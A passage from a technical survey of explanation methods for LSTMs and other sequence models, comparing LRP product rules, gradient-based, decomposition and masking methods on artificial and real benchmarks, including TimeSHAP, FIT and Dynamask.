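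The stabilizer can cause a more ordinary failure, in which LRP gives a score of zero to inputs whose effects on the cell cancel out. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of a one-unit LSTM by hand so that each "a" raised its cell by a fixed amount and each "b" lowered it by the same amount. After equal numbers of both, the cell was back at 0, and LRP gave every letter up to that point a score of zero. Hao then set the open gates slightly below 1, so that the cell returned close to 0 but not exactly to it. With open gates at 0.998, LRP still gave such stretches zero scores in 6.5 per cent of the test strings, and with gates much closer to 1, it did so in more than 90 per cent.

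This seems avoidable. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that LRP without a stabilizer is the same, in a linear layer, as Gradient × Input, the method that multiplies each value by its gradient. If R_j is z_j times its gradient, then

$$a_i\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} = \sum_j a_i w_{ij}\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j} = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

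A program can compute the left-hand side without dividing by anything, so it needs no ε.

### Dividing a product between gate and signal

Gates don't fit this scheme because they multiply. Suppose a forget gate g = 0.5 multiplies a cell value s = 4, and the product, 2, also has a relevance of 2. The scheme doesn't determine how much of that relevance belongs to the gate and how much to the cell value.

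Gradient × Input gives both factors the same score. The derivative of gs with respect to g is s, so the gate gets 0.5 × 4 = 2. The derivative with respect to s is g, so the signal gets 4 × 0.5 = 2. The scores add up to 4, twice the product. For a product of n independent factors, the scores would add up to n times the product. In an LSTM, the content of an early word passes through an input gate, a forget gate at every step and an output gate, so the excess could become large.

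When gates are saturated, the credit that Gradient × Input gives them is often too small to notice. A gate is a sigmoid of some sum a, and the sigmoid is nearly flat when the gate is almost fully open. At a = 2 the gate is 0.88, and Gradient × Input credits the gate's sum with 24 per cent as much as the signal. At a = 6 the gate is 0.998 and the figure falls to 1.5 per cent, so Gradient × Input hardly differs from a method that ignores gates. In Hao's counting network the gates were fully saturated, and Gradient × Input gave each letter the expected sign and similar weight. But when Hao increased the weights of another counting LSTM until the candidate values, which carry the signal, reached the flat part of tanh, Gradient × Input gave every letter a score of zero.

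LRP researchers have proposed four ways to divide the relevance R of a product without counting it twice:

| Rule | Gate's share | Signal's share | g = 0.5, s = 4, R = 2 | g = 0.5, s = −4, R = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | 0 | R | 0 and 2 | 0 and −2 |
| Proportional | gR / (g + s) | sR / (g + s) | 0.22 and 1.78 | 0.29 and −2.29 |
| Absolute | \|g\|R / (\|g\| + \|s\|) | \|s\|R / (\|g\| + \|s\|) | 0.22 and 1.78 | −0.22 and −1.78 |
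| Half | R / 2 | R / 2 | 1 and 1 | −1 and −1 |

The proportional rule is modelled on the one for sums, where it makes sense to compare the sizes of the terms. In a product the comparison means little, because doubling the gate has the same effect on the result as doubling the signal, however large either is. The rule also becomes unstable when g and s nearly cancel. With g = 0.5 and s = −0.51, the denominator is −0.01, and the shares are −50 and 51 times R. Taking absolute values removes this instability but keeps the doubtful comparison.

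In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) introduced signal-take-all, which gives all of a product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate has already had its effect in the forward pass. A gate of 0.5 instead of 1 halves the product, which then contributes less to the next sum and receives less relevance from it to pass on to the signal.

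This has a consequence for long sequences. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, follow the relevance back through a simplified memory cell whose candidate values depend only on the current input. Let R_T be the relevance of the final cell value c_T. The content written at step t then receives

$$R_t = \frac{R_T}{c_T}\; i_t\, g_t \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k$$

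where i_t g_t is the gated content that entered the cell. The product of forget gates is the same factor as in the leaky sum. With gates at 0.9 the score of the first of 40 steps falls to 1.6 per cent of its original strength, as it should, because that is how much of the content is left. So LRP scores fade through forgetting, as gradients do, but on the latch they don't fade.

Signal-take-all is easy to implement but just as easy to get wrong. The programmer treats the gate as a constant in the backward pass and multiplies the resulting gradient by the input. The saturated tanh of the signal needs a similar adjustment. Arras and colleagues report in their 2019 chapter that an earlier comparison of LSTM explanations sent ordinary gradients through the products, so its "LRP" scores did not add up to the output. They regard its results for LRP as inconclusive.

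### The Deep Taylor argument and its conditions

In the same chapter, Arras and colleagues use deep Taylor decomposition to give a mathematical reason for signal-take-all. This method approximates the relevance of a layer's output as a function of the layer's inputs, then expands that function around a nearby point where it is zero. Each first-order term of the expansion is one input's share of the relevance.

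Let z_g and z_s be the sums that enter the gate and the signal before squashing. The approximation is

$$\hat R(z_g, z_s) = c\;\sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s)$$

where c is a constant. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the function is zero only where z_s = 0. The nearest such point keeps z_g as it is and sets z_s to 0. The two first-order terms are

$$R_g = c\,\sigma'(z_g)\tanh(0)\,(z_g - z_g) = 0, \qquad R_s = c\,\sigma(z_g)\,\tanh'(0)\,(z_s - 0) = c\,\sigma(z_g)\,z_s$$

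The gate gets nothing and the signal gets the rest.

The argument requires the relevance arriving at the product to be roughly proportional to the product's value, otherwise c isn't constant. z_s must also be in the nearly linear range of tanh, because the term for the signal contains z_s where the function contains tanh(z_s). At z_s = 0.5 these are 0.50 and 0.46, but at z_s = 2 they are 2.00 and 0.96, and the expansion gives the signal more than twice the relevance available. Arras and colleagues point out that the match is exact if the network uses the identity or a rectifier instead of tanh. If the signal is a sigmoid, it never reaches zero, and the argument no longer singles it out.

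Even when the conditions hold, the argument depends on comparing the actual state with a chosen reference state in which the signal is absent and the gate is unchanged. That choice is reasonable if gates only regulate the flow of information, but a network may also use a gate to represent information.

Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the total reward in a small game in which an agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins. Coins count only if the agent has already picked up a moneybag. The network had no forget or output gates, and its input gate received only the network's previous outputs. It learned to store whether the agent had the moneybag, and this stored value opened the input gate of a coin counter. Signal-take-all gave relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The proportional and half rules did give the moneybag relevance, though a little relevance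 remained in the cell.

Their tests on standard LSTMs with known answers favoured signal-take-all, and the proportional and half rules did poorly. Together with the coin game, this suggests that the right rule depends on what a particular trained network uses its gates for, which someone explaining the network usually doesn't know in advance.

### Splitting the state instead of the score

Two other methods go forwards through the sequence and keep account of where the content of the state came from.

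Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced contextual decomposition in 2018. The user picks a phrase, and the method splits every hidden state and every cell into two parts,

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

where β is what the phrase contributed on its own and γ is everything that involves other words. The final score is then Wβ_T + Wγ_T, and Wβ_T is the score of the phrase.

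Weighted sums split without difficulty. For tanh, the method averages over the orders in which one could add the terms. With two terms, the share of a is

$$\tfrac12\big[\tanh(a) + \tanh(a+b) - \tanh(b)\big]$$

and the shares of a and b add up to tanh(a + b). The sigmoids in the gates get the same treatment, so that each gate becomes a sum of contributions. The product of a gate and a signal then expands into several terms, and the method assigns each term to β or γ.

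Suppose the phrase contributes 0.2 to a gate and 3 to a signal, and the other words contribute 0.3 and 1. The product is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The phrase gets only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, and the other words, scored as a phrase of their own, would get 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The remaining 1.1 comes from each group's gate contribution multiplying the other group's signal contribution, and neither score includes it. Contextual decomposition therefore avoids the question of how to divide a product, but the scores of separate phrases don't add up to the output. This is useful for a phrase like "not good", because the difference between the phrase's score and the sum of its two words' scores measures their interaction. The method is slower than LRP because it has to run once for each step to score every step separately.

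Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, took a simpler route. One might score a word by how much the state changed when the network read it, h_t − h_{t−1}. This goes wrong as soon as the network forgets. In a leaky sum with f = 0.9, an input of 1 followed by an input of 0 gives the states 1 and 0.9, and the empty second input would get a score of −0.1. Du and colleagues instead write the update as

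$$h_t = \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1} + \tilde h_t$$

where α_t is the fraction of each unit carried over and h̃_t is what the network added at step t. The score of word t for class c is what the network added, reduced by all later forgetting:

$$S(x_t) = W_c\big(\alpha_T \odot \alpha_{T-1} \odot \cdots \odot \alpha_{t+1} \odot \tilde h_t\big), \qquad \tilde h_t = h_t - \alpha_t \odot h_{t-1}$$

Du and colleagues' method needs only the states and gates from one ordinary run. In the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM without a separate memory cell, the fraction of the previous state carried forward is one of the gates, and the scores add up exactly to the output. For the LSTM, Du and colleagues have to approximate the cell by h_t/o_t, which ignores the tanh between them, and they set the carried fraction α_t to f_t o_t / o_{t−1}. The approximation is 3 per cent too low for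 a cell value of 0.3, but for a cell value of 3 it gives 0.995, about a third of the true value.

Du and colleagues also define a score for phrases, for example to show that "not dislike" is less negative than "dislike". Under their formula, a phrase's score always equals the sum of its words' scores. The effect of "not" on "dislike" can therefore appear only in the score of "dislike", whose added content h̃_t depends on the state after "not". Contextual decomposition separates this interaction, while additive decomposition includes it in the later word's score.

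The latch is a plain tanh layer with no term that carries the old state over directly, so α_t is 0 and the additive method attributes the whole state to the last step. A GRU that rewrites its state at every step would give the same result. The table compares the methods on both examples, with a first input of 1 for the leaky sum and a pulse of 2 for the latch.

| Method | Leaky sum, f = 0.9, 39 steps later | Latch, ten steps later |
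|---|---|---|
| Change in the state when the first input is removed | 0.016 | 0.96 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.016 | 0.000000002 |
| LRP | 0.016 | 0.96 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.016 | 0.96 |
| Additive decomposition | 0.016 | 0 |

All the methods handle forgetting correctly. They differ on storage, where the result depends on how each method treats a saturated unit and a state that the network rewrites. Recurrence therefore weakens the mathematics of attribution for gradients and additive decomposition, but much less for LRP and contextual decomposition.

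### The same rules in transformers

Transformers also multiply two signals computed from the input, value vectors (which carry content from each position) and attention weights. Explaining a transformer therefore raises the same question of how to divide a product's relevance between its factors. Arras and colleagues (2025) note that the first full set of LRP rules for transformers, from 2022, treats the attention weights as constants, which amounts to signal-take-all. AttnLRP, a variant from 2024, uses the half rule. Other researchers have since extended LRP to Mamba, a recent state-space model.

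Arras and colleagues compared the two rules on about 28,000 sentences from Wikipedia in which a language model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. At least one noun of the other number stands between the subject and the verb. For the sentences that a model got right, they assumed that the evidence lay in the subject, and checked whether the subject was among the two words or word pieces with the highest scores:

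| Model | Signal-take-all (LRP) | Half rule (AttnLRP) | Gradient × Input | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 69% | 78% | 29% | 8% |
| GPT-2, small | 74% | 71% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-2, XL | 82% | 78% | 32% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 69% | 88% | 37% | 24% |

Both rules are far better than plain Gradient × Input, which did no better than chance on the small GPT-2. The half rule did better on BERT and Llama, while signal-take-all did better on both versions of GPT-2. The models consist of largely similar parts, and Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference.

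## Tests on sequences where the right explanation is known

Testing explanations on natural sentences, as in the test with singular and plural verbs, requires assuming which words the network used. An artificial task requires fewer assumptions because the experimenter decides which parts of each input determine the answer. The experimenter trains a network until it solves the task, then checks whether an explanation method finds those parts.

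### Adding and subtracting two numbers

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) tested explanations of LSTMs on a small arithmetic task. They knew of no earlier test of a recurrent explanation method on a problem with known relevance values. Each step of the input has two slots, one with a random number and one with zero. The number is in the first slot at two steps, a and b, and in the second slot at all others. The network has to output the sum of the numbers at a and b, n_a + n_b, in one version of the task and their difference, n_a − n_b, in the other.

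The right explanation follows from the arithmetic. Step a should score n_a, and step b should score n_b for addition and −n_b for subtraction. All other steps should score zero.

For each version, Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs with a single hidden unit. The training sequences had 4 to 10 steps and the test sequences 13 or 14. All the networks solved the task almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 0.0001. The table gives the correlation of each method's scores with the first and second numbers, and the share of all relevance that went to the two steps that mattered. The four LRP rules are the ones compared in the previous section.

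| Method | Addition: correlations | Addition: share | Subtraction: correlations | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 and −0.99 | 99% |
| Gradient × Input | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% | 0.98 and −0.99 | 98% |
| Masking | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% | 0.99 and −0.69 | 25% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00 and 1.00 | 100% | −0.26 and −0.50 | 49% |
| LRP, half rule | 0.29 and 0.51 | 54% | 0.08 and −0.29 | 42% |
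| LRP, proportional rule | 0.01 and 0.10 | 18% | 0.03 and −0.08 | 15% |
| LRP, absolute rule | 0.07 and 0.12 | 18% | 0.01 and −0.23 | 15% |

On subtraction, the proportional and absolute rules did no better than spreading the relevance evenly, which would give two steps out of 13 or 14 about 15 per cent of the total.

Masking and contextual decomposition passed the addition test but failed the subtraction test. The order of the numbers doesn't matter for addition, but for subtraction the network has to keep track of which came first, and it uses its gates to do this.

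Arras and colleagues suggest that masking fails because every training sequence contained two relevant numbers, so the network was never trained on sequences with only one. That could explain errors at steps a and b, but masking assigned three quarters of the relevance to other steps, and masking those steps leaves both numbers in place. Another reason may be that masking sets both slots of a step to zero, and no step in the training data had two zeros. The masking scores correctly measure how the network responds to such inputs, but that is of little use for understanding its output for the original sequence.

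For contextual decomposition, they suspect the cause is saturated gates, where its way of splitting a squashing function into contributions becomes inaccurate. The interactions it leaves out of each word's score may also matter, since the second number counts negatively only because another number came before it.

Arras and colleagues regard the task as a necessary but not sufficient test, and their second experiment shows why. They used an LSTM that sorts film-review sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive, and deleted up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences. For sentences the network had classified correctly, they deleted the highest-scoring words first and measured how far accuracy fell. On their scale, 0 is the effect of deleting random words and 100 the effect of deleting the words that masking picks out. Signal-take-all scored 97 and contextual decomposition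 92, but Gradient × Input scored only 66. The proportional rule scored 15, and the other two LRP rules did no better than random deletion.

Masking was almost certain to pass this test, because it chooses words by blanking them one at a time and recording how the output changes. The success of contextual decomposition is more informative. The sentiment of a review often depends more on individual words than on their order, so the task may be closer to addition than to subtraction. Gradient × Input had the opposite problem, as it solved the arithmetic but did worse on a larger network, and only signal-take-all did well on both.

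### Boxes hidden in noise

The arithmetic sequences have at most 14 steps, which leaves little time for scores to fade. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) tested for vanishing saliency on sequences of 100 steps, each with 100 features of random noise. In one block of steps and features, the box, they added 1 to every value for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. Only the box distinguishes the classes, so a network that can tell them apart must use it.

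They placed the box in the first 30 steps, in steps 30 to 70 or in the last 30, trained an LSTM to name the class after the last step, and drew gradient saliency maps. When the box was early or in the middle, the maps showed importance only in the last few steps, which contained nothing but noise. The table gives each network's accuracy and the overlap score of its maps. The second network uses max pooling, which takes each hidden unit's highest value across all steps instead of its value at the last step. The third applies attention to the hidden states, and the fourth uses the remedy Ismail and colleagues propose.

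| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 53.4%, overlap 0.000 | 98.6%, overlap 0.000 | 100%, overlap 0.019 |
| LSTM with max pooling | 99.9%, overlap 0.002 | 100%, overlap 0.001 | 100%, overlap 0.002 |
| LSTM with attention to hidden states | 100%, overlap 0.048 | 100%, overlap 0.048 | 100%, overlap 0.045 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 100%, overlap 0.103 | 100%, overlap 0.124 | 100%, overlap 0.110 |

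The early box is the most striking example but the weakest evidence that a long delay makes a trained recurrent network hard to explain. The plain LSTM's accuracy was 53.4 per cent, which is close to guessing when there are two classes. It had hardly learned to use the box, so a map that leaves the box dark is correct. The same is true of three further data sets, with boxes in varying positions or several boxes, on which the plain LSTM scored between 49 and 53 per cent. These results show instead that a long delay makes a recurrent network hard to train, which Bengio and colleagues had explained in 1994.

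The middle box does show this. The plain LSTM was right 98.6 per cent of the time, so it must have kept information from the box through at least 30 steps of noise, yet the overlap was zero.

The LSTM with max pooling solved all three tasks, and its maps also missed the box. This is good evidence that gradient maps can miss information a network uses, but weaker evidence that fading over time is the cause. Max pooling connects the output directly to the step at which each unit peaked, and the overlap was as low for late boxes as for early ones. The maps were probably dim for another reason, perhaps saturated units.

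The overlap score has its own problems. Ismail and colleagues define it as

$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}$$

where x_i is an input value and R_i its saliency. This compares the map with the input instead of with the box. A map that copied the input, noise included, would score a perfect 1. A map with a value of 1 everywhere in the box and 0 everywhere else would score only about 0.1 if the box covered 30 steps and 40 features. The score also depends on brightness, so a faint map with the right pattern scores close to zero.

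Their other measure does use the true box. It is the distance between the map and a correct one, which is 1 for a blank map and 0 for a perfect map. For the middle box, the plain LSTM scored 1.003, which confirms that its map was useless. The network with input-cell attention scored 0.891, better than a blank map but still far from a correct one.

Ismail and colleagues explain the fading with a formula in which every step multiplies the gradient by the output gate, the slope of tanh and the forget gate. This seems to overstate the problem. Along the memory cell, each step multiplies the gradient only by the forget gate. The output gate and tanh apply once, when the network reads out the last cell. With a forget gate of 0.95, an output gate of 0.5 and a cell near zero, about two ten-billionths of the gradient remain after 30 steps under their formula, compared with 21 per cent along the cell.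 The maps did fade, but the formula doesn't establish why.

### Input-cell attention and the brain-scan test

The remedy changes what the LSTM receives. At step t, input-cell attention replaces the current input with a summary of all inputs so far:

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

The rows of X_t are the inputs x_1 to x_t, and each row of A_t contains weights that add up to 1. Each row of M_t is therefore a weighted average of the inputs. In the experiments, Ismail and colleagues averaged these rows into a single vector and fed it to the LSTM in place of x_t. The gradient can then go from the last step to any input without passing through the states in between.

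Like other attention methods, this one requires training a new network. Because the last step receives a summary of the whole sequence, the new network may depend much less on its recurrent state than the old one did.

The most convincing part of the study uses real brain scans of volunteers. Each sample records activity in 360 brain regions over 38 steps of either a gambling game or a memory task, followed by 10 steps of rest, and the network has to identify the task. Ismail and colleagues first trained networks on the rest steps alone. These did no better than chance, so the rest steps contain nothing useful for identifying the task.

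A plain LSTM trained on the whole sequence nevertheless had more than 70 per cent of its most salient features in the rest steps, which make up 21 per cent of the sample. Removing the top tenth of the features on its own map lowered its accuracy by 2 per cent, while removing the top tenth on the other network's map lowered it by 6 per cent. The plain LSTM therefore relied more on the top features from the other network's map than on those from its own. This comparison doesn't depend on the overlap score, and it avoids the early-box problem because the network's accuracy had to come from the task steps.

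### Networks with hand-set weights

In these experiments, the researchers knew which inputs determined the correct answer, but not how the trained networks arrived at it. Hao avoided this uncertainty by choosing every weight of four LSTMs by hand. The simplest is the letter-counting network from the previous section. Two others solve the harder problem of deciding whether a string of the letters a to d contains "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", with other letters allowed between the two.

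Hao's two networks for this task give the same correct answer for every string, but they compute it differently. One network's memory cell keeps running counts of each letter and of the letters that complete a pair. The other network simulates a finite-state automaton. Its forget gate clears the cell at every step, and the network writes a new state based on the old state and the current letter.

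Hao compared explanation methods on the two networks by repeatedly deleting the highest-scoring letter from a string and recomputing the scores until no pair was left. A good explanation should require few deletions. The table gives the average share of the string deleted, over 100 random strings.

| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 43% | 43% |
| Integrated gradients | 48% | 95% |
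| Masking | 62% | 53% |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 64% | 96% |
| Gradient × Input | 66% | 96% |
| Plain gradient | 98% | 96% |
| Random order | 96% | 96% |

Integrated gradients scored close to the best possible result on one network and no better than random on the other. The gradient depends on how the output would change for inputs between real letters, such as half an "a". The two networks can differ on these inputs even though they agree on every actual string. Integrated gradients even gave visibly different heat maps for three versions of the counting network whose counters differed in scale by less than 0.001.

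On the automaton network, the plain gradient, Gradient × Input and LRP gave their entire score to the last letter. LRP gave full credit to an early pulse in the latch from the previous section, so it can recover some stored information that gradients miss, but the automaton result shows that it doesn't recover all of it.

Masking did best on the automaton network, but partly because it again changed the computation in a way Hao hadn't intended. Replacing a letter with zeros returned the network to its starting state, as if the string began at the next letter. A letter's masking score therefore shows whether the part of the string after it would get a different answer from the whole string.

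The fourth network reads brackets of two kinds and predicts which kind has to close next. All the gradient-based methods gave zero everywhere, because Hao had set the weights so high that tanh was flat. LRP correctly marked the matching bracket. It also correctly gave smaller scores to the other unclosed brackets, because the network uses them, with smaller weights, to determine which bracket is on top of the stack.

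Training probably doesn't produce networks as saturated as Hao's. But Hao cites earlier research in which LSTMs learned to count in their memory cells. The automata that Giles, Omlin and others extracted in the 1990s suggest that some trained networks also work in the second way. Someone with an ordinary trained LSTM doesn't know which of these it resembles, so they can't tell from this table which method to use.

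### The same signals without recurrence

If recurrence is the main obstacle, explanations should improve in networks without it. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) compared an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), a CNN whose filters slide only along time. They applied ten saliency methods to each network on 70 artificial data sets, each with 50 features at 50 time steps. The data sets differed in the size of their boxes and in whether the boxes moved between samples, and in some only a few features or time steps mattered.

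The design corrects two weaknesses of earlier tests. The researchers reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95 per cent, so each network had learned something that could be explained. When they masked a value, they replaced it with a new random value from the process that generated the background, so the masked sequence still resembled the training data.

They measured precision, the share of the saliency that falls on informative values, and recall, the share of the informative values that a map highlights. Both depended more on the network than on the saliency method. The LSTM's accuracy fell about as fast when they masked values in random order as when they masked the values a method had marked as important. They concluded that an LSTM is very hard to interpret with any saliency method.

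That conclusion is too broad, because the ten methods don't include LRP with the signal-take-all rule, which did best in the arithmetic test. They do include DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input. But Arras and colleagues point out that DeepLIFT's developers did not design it for networks that multiply signals.

Vanishing gradients alone also don't explain the result, because three of the ten methods mask or shuffle inputs without using gradients, and the LSTM's results with them were apparently no better than random either. Redundancy may be part of the reason. In the data sets with large boxes, more than 35 per cent of the 2,500 values are informative, so removing any one of them changes almost nothing.

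Removing recurrence did not solve the problem. For the TCN and the transformer, the methods often found the right moments but then marked nearly every feature at those moments, informative or not. Ismail's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series* (2022), describes these as separate failures. In recurrent networks, saliency vanishes over time, while in the others, the methods fail to separate when something happened from which feature it happened in.

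Another comparison helps locate the second failure. Ismail and colleagues gave the same data to an ordinary CNN, treating each sequence as a picture with time along one side and features along the other. The CNN's maps marked the right features at the right times. The TCN's maps also became readable when they rearranged each input into one long series with a single feature.

These methods can explain a convolutional network well or badly on the same data, depending on how the data are arranged as input. A TCN treats features as channels and adds them together in its first layer, so its feature maps have a time axis but no feature axis. This may be why the quality of the explanations differs, although Ismail and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open. They also warn against treating every time series as a picture, because this often makes the network less accurate.

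On this evidence, recurrence can explain at most part of the gap. Saliency methods developed on pictures did worst on recurrent networks, but they also failed on networks without recurrence once each step had several features.

### Rescaling in two steps

The remedy in the benchmark, temporal saliency rescaling, leaves the network as it is. The user first computes an ordinary saliency map R(X). Then the user sets all features at step t to zero, which gives a new input X^(t), computes the map again, and adds up the changes over all features j and steps s:

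$$\Delta_t = \sum_{j,s}\big|R_{j,s}(X) - R_{j,s}(X^{(t)})\big|$$

A large Δ_t means step t is important. For steps where Δ_t exceeds a chosen threshold, the user repeats this with one feature masked at a time to score each feature. The final score is the step's score times the feature's score.

In principle, this could help even when the gradient for early steps has vanished. Masking an early step changes the hidden state, which can alter the gradient at later steps, where the map still has high values. Ismail and colleagues report clearer maps for all their networks and most of the methods, but their table of scores for the remedy covers only the TCN. There, rescaling a gradient map raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 for middle boxes and from 0.225 to 0.335 for moving ones. These results are modest, since a random ranking would normally score about 0.35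 on data with this many informative values.

The method is also slow. If a tenth of the 50 steps pass the threshold, it computes about 300 saliency maps to produce one final map. A faster version scores steps and features separately and needs 100.

### From artificial signals to real ones

In the published reviews of *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (NeurIPS 2020), one reviewer objected that six of the seven data sets in the submitted paper were really pictures with one axis relabelled as time. Another noted that the paper gives little theoretical insight into why LSTMs are harder to interpret. The final version uses backgrounds from seven processes, and in several of them, part of each value carries over to the next step, as in real signals. The informative part is still mostly a constant added to a block of values. But a doctor may recognize an irregular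 heartbeat from the interval between two beats, and then it isn't obvious which values an explanation should mark.

In its summary of the reviews, NeurIPS agreed that results on artificial data may not carry over to real data, but it accepted the paper partly because such data could serve as a "unit test". A unit test checks one small part of a program, so it can reveal a fault, but passing it is only weak evidence that the whole program works. Similarly, the results on the subtraction task are good evidence against the half rule on standard LSTMs, but much weaker evidence that signal-take-all will work on a network with hundreds of units.

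None of these experiments includes a network that combines convolutional and recurrent parts, so they would miss a fault that arises only where the two parts meet. However, CLEVR-XAI, a set of questions about computer-generated scenes, provides known correct explanations for networks that combine images with language.

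## Masking inputs and reading attention weights in trained sequence models

Masking the input and reading attention weights both avoid passing scores back through the gates. The tests on artificial sequences included only the simplest form of masking, which failed on the subtraction task. On real data, where nobody knows the right explanation in advance, researchers have used more careful forms of masking and checked both masking and attention weights by intervening on trained networks.

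### What to put in place of a removed step

A network that takes hourly measurements as input requires a number for every hour, so masking a heart rate means replacing it with another value. A zero would mean that the patient's heart had stopped, which may never occur in the training data. Copying the previous hour's value gives a realistic record but may remove almost no information, because consecutive measurements tend to be similar.

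The replacement also changes h_t and, through it, every later state and how far the gates open for inputs that the experimenter left unchanged. If the replacement is unrealistic, the network may remain in states that never arise in ordinary use for the rest of the sequence.

There are also many values to test. Two days of hourly records with 31 measurements contain 1,488 values, and some may matter only in combination.

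### Sharing the score among events

Masking one part at a time is misleading when either of two parts would be enough on its own, like the pulse and the small later inputs in the latch example. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by trying every combination of parts. Let N be the set of all m parts, and let v(S) be the network's output when only the parts in S keep their real values. The Shapley value of part i is

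$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change in the output when part i is restored to its real value, taken over all possible orders of restoring the parts. In the latch, the pulse and the later inputs get about 0.48 each. The values always add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for a fully masked one.

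Each additional part doubles the number of combinations, so KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, runs the network on a random sample of them and fits a linear model to the outputs to estimate the Shapley values. But when applied to an RNN in the usual way, it masks only the features of the latest input and leaves the hidden state unchanged, so it attributes nothing to earlier events.

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) extends KernelSHAP to whole sequences. It masks an event by replacing its features with their averages over the training data. To limit the number of combinations, it first groups older events into one part. It chooses which events to group by splitting the sequence just before the last event and computing the Shapley values of the two parts exactly from four model runs. It then moves the split back one event at a time until the older part's Shapley value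 falls below a tolerance, such as 0.025.

Suppose the output is 0.10 with everything masked, 0.11 with only the older part, 0.55 with only the recent part and 0.57 with both. The older part gets ½(0.01 + 0.02) = 0.015, which is small enough that TimeSHAP treats all the older events as one group. It then estimates Shapley values for this group and for each recent event. It can also score a feature by masking it at every event.

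Bento and colleagues used TimeSHAP on a network with a GRU layer that detects stolen bank accounts. In 1,000 flagged sequences, grouping old events together reduced the median number of parts from 138.5 to 14. The estimates remained unstable, with a standard deviation over ten runs of 0.98 times the mean, compared with 1.71 times without grouping. Grouping can also hide important events, because the total for the old events may be close to zero when one raises the score and another lowers it.

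On average, the latest event accounted for 41 per cent of the score. In one account with 286 events, it contributed only 0.001 to a score of 0.84, while a change to the account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. A login and a transaction followed the change, and this sequence is a well-known pattern in stolen accounts.

This agreement with what fraud analysts know makes the explanation plausible, but doesn't show that it is faithful. Bento and colleagues also found that two features with scores of zero had the same value throughout the data. Masking replaced each value with an identical average, so the scores had to be zero. The customer's age provides better evidence. It received a high score, and a later audit that didn't depend on the explanations found that the network's rate of false alarms was different for older customers. However, the network could also have inferred age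 from other features.

### Realistic replacements

A second network can supply more realistic values than an average. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, used one in FIT, a method for networks that make a new prediction at every step. FIT leaves the past unchanged and scores a new measurement by how much of the latest change in the prediction it accounts for:

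$$I = \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) - \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1,S})$$

Here p_t is the prediction from all measurements up to step t, p_{t−1} is the prediction without the measurements from step t, and p_{t−1,S} is the prediction when only the measurement in question is known at step t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

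To compute p_{t−1,S}, FIT needs values for the other measurements at step t. The second network, trained on the same kind of records, generates plausible ones from the patient's past and the one known measurement. FIT averages the predictions over many samples. Suppose a patient's risk of death rises from 20 to 60 per cent in one hour, and blood pressure alone would have raised it to 50. The two divergences are 0.38 and 0.02, so blood pressure scores 0.36. A measurement that alone would have left the risk at 20 per cent scores zero.

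FIT therefore measures only immediate effects, which is a serious limitation for explaining a recurrent network. If the network stores a measurement now and uses it ten hours later, the measurement may get no credit, and FIT attributes the later change to whatever arrived at that hour. Tonekaboni and colleagues leave delayed effects to future work.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, instead fit one mask to the whole record. Their method, Dynamask, gives feature i at step t a mask value m between 0 and 1 and blends the real value with an average μ of the same feature at neighbouring steps:

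$$x'_{t,i} = m_{t,i}\,x_{t,i} + (1-m_{t,i})\,\mu_{t,i}$$

The method runs the network on the blended record and adjusts the mask to keep the prediction close to the original. A penalty pushes a chosen fraction of the mask values towards 1 and the rest towards 0, and an optional second penalty discourages jumps in the mask values from one step to the next. The user can repeat this with different fractions and keep the smallest one that still reproduces the prediction to a given accuracy.

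Replacing a value with the average of its neighbours preserves its context, but it can't remove a value that stays constant. If a patient's blood pressure is dangerously low for all 48 hours, the average is just as low, so the mask can't show that the low pressure mattered. Dynamask also adjusts its mask by sending the error back through the network, so vanishing gradients may still weaken the signal for early steps.

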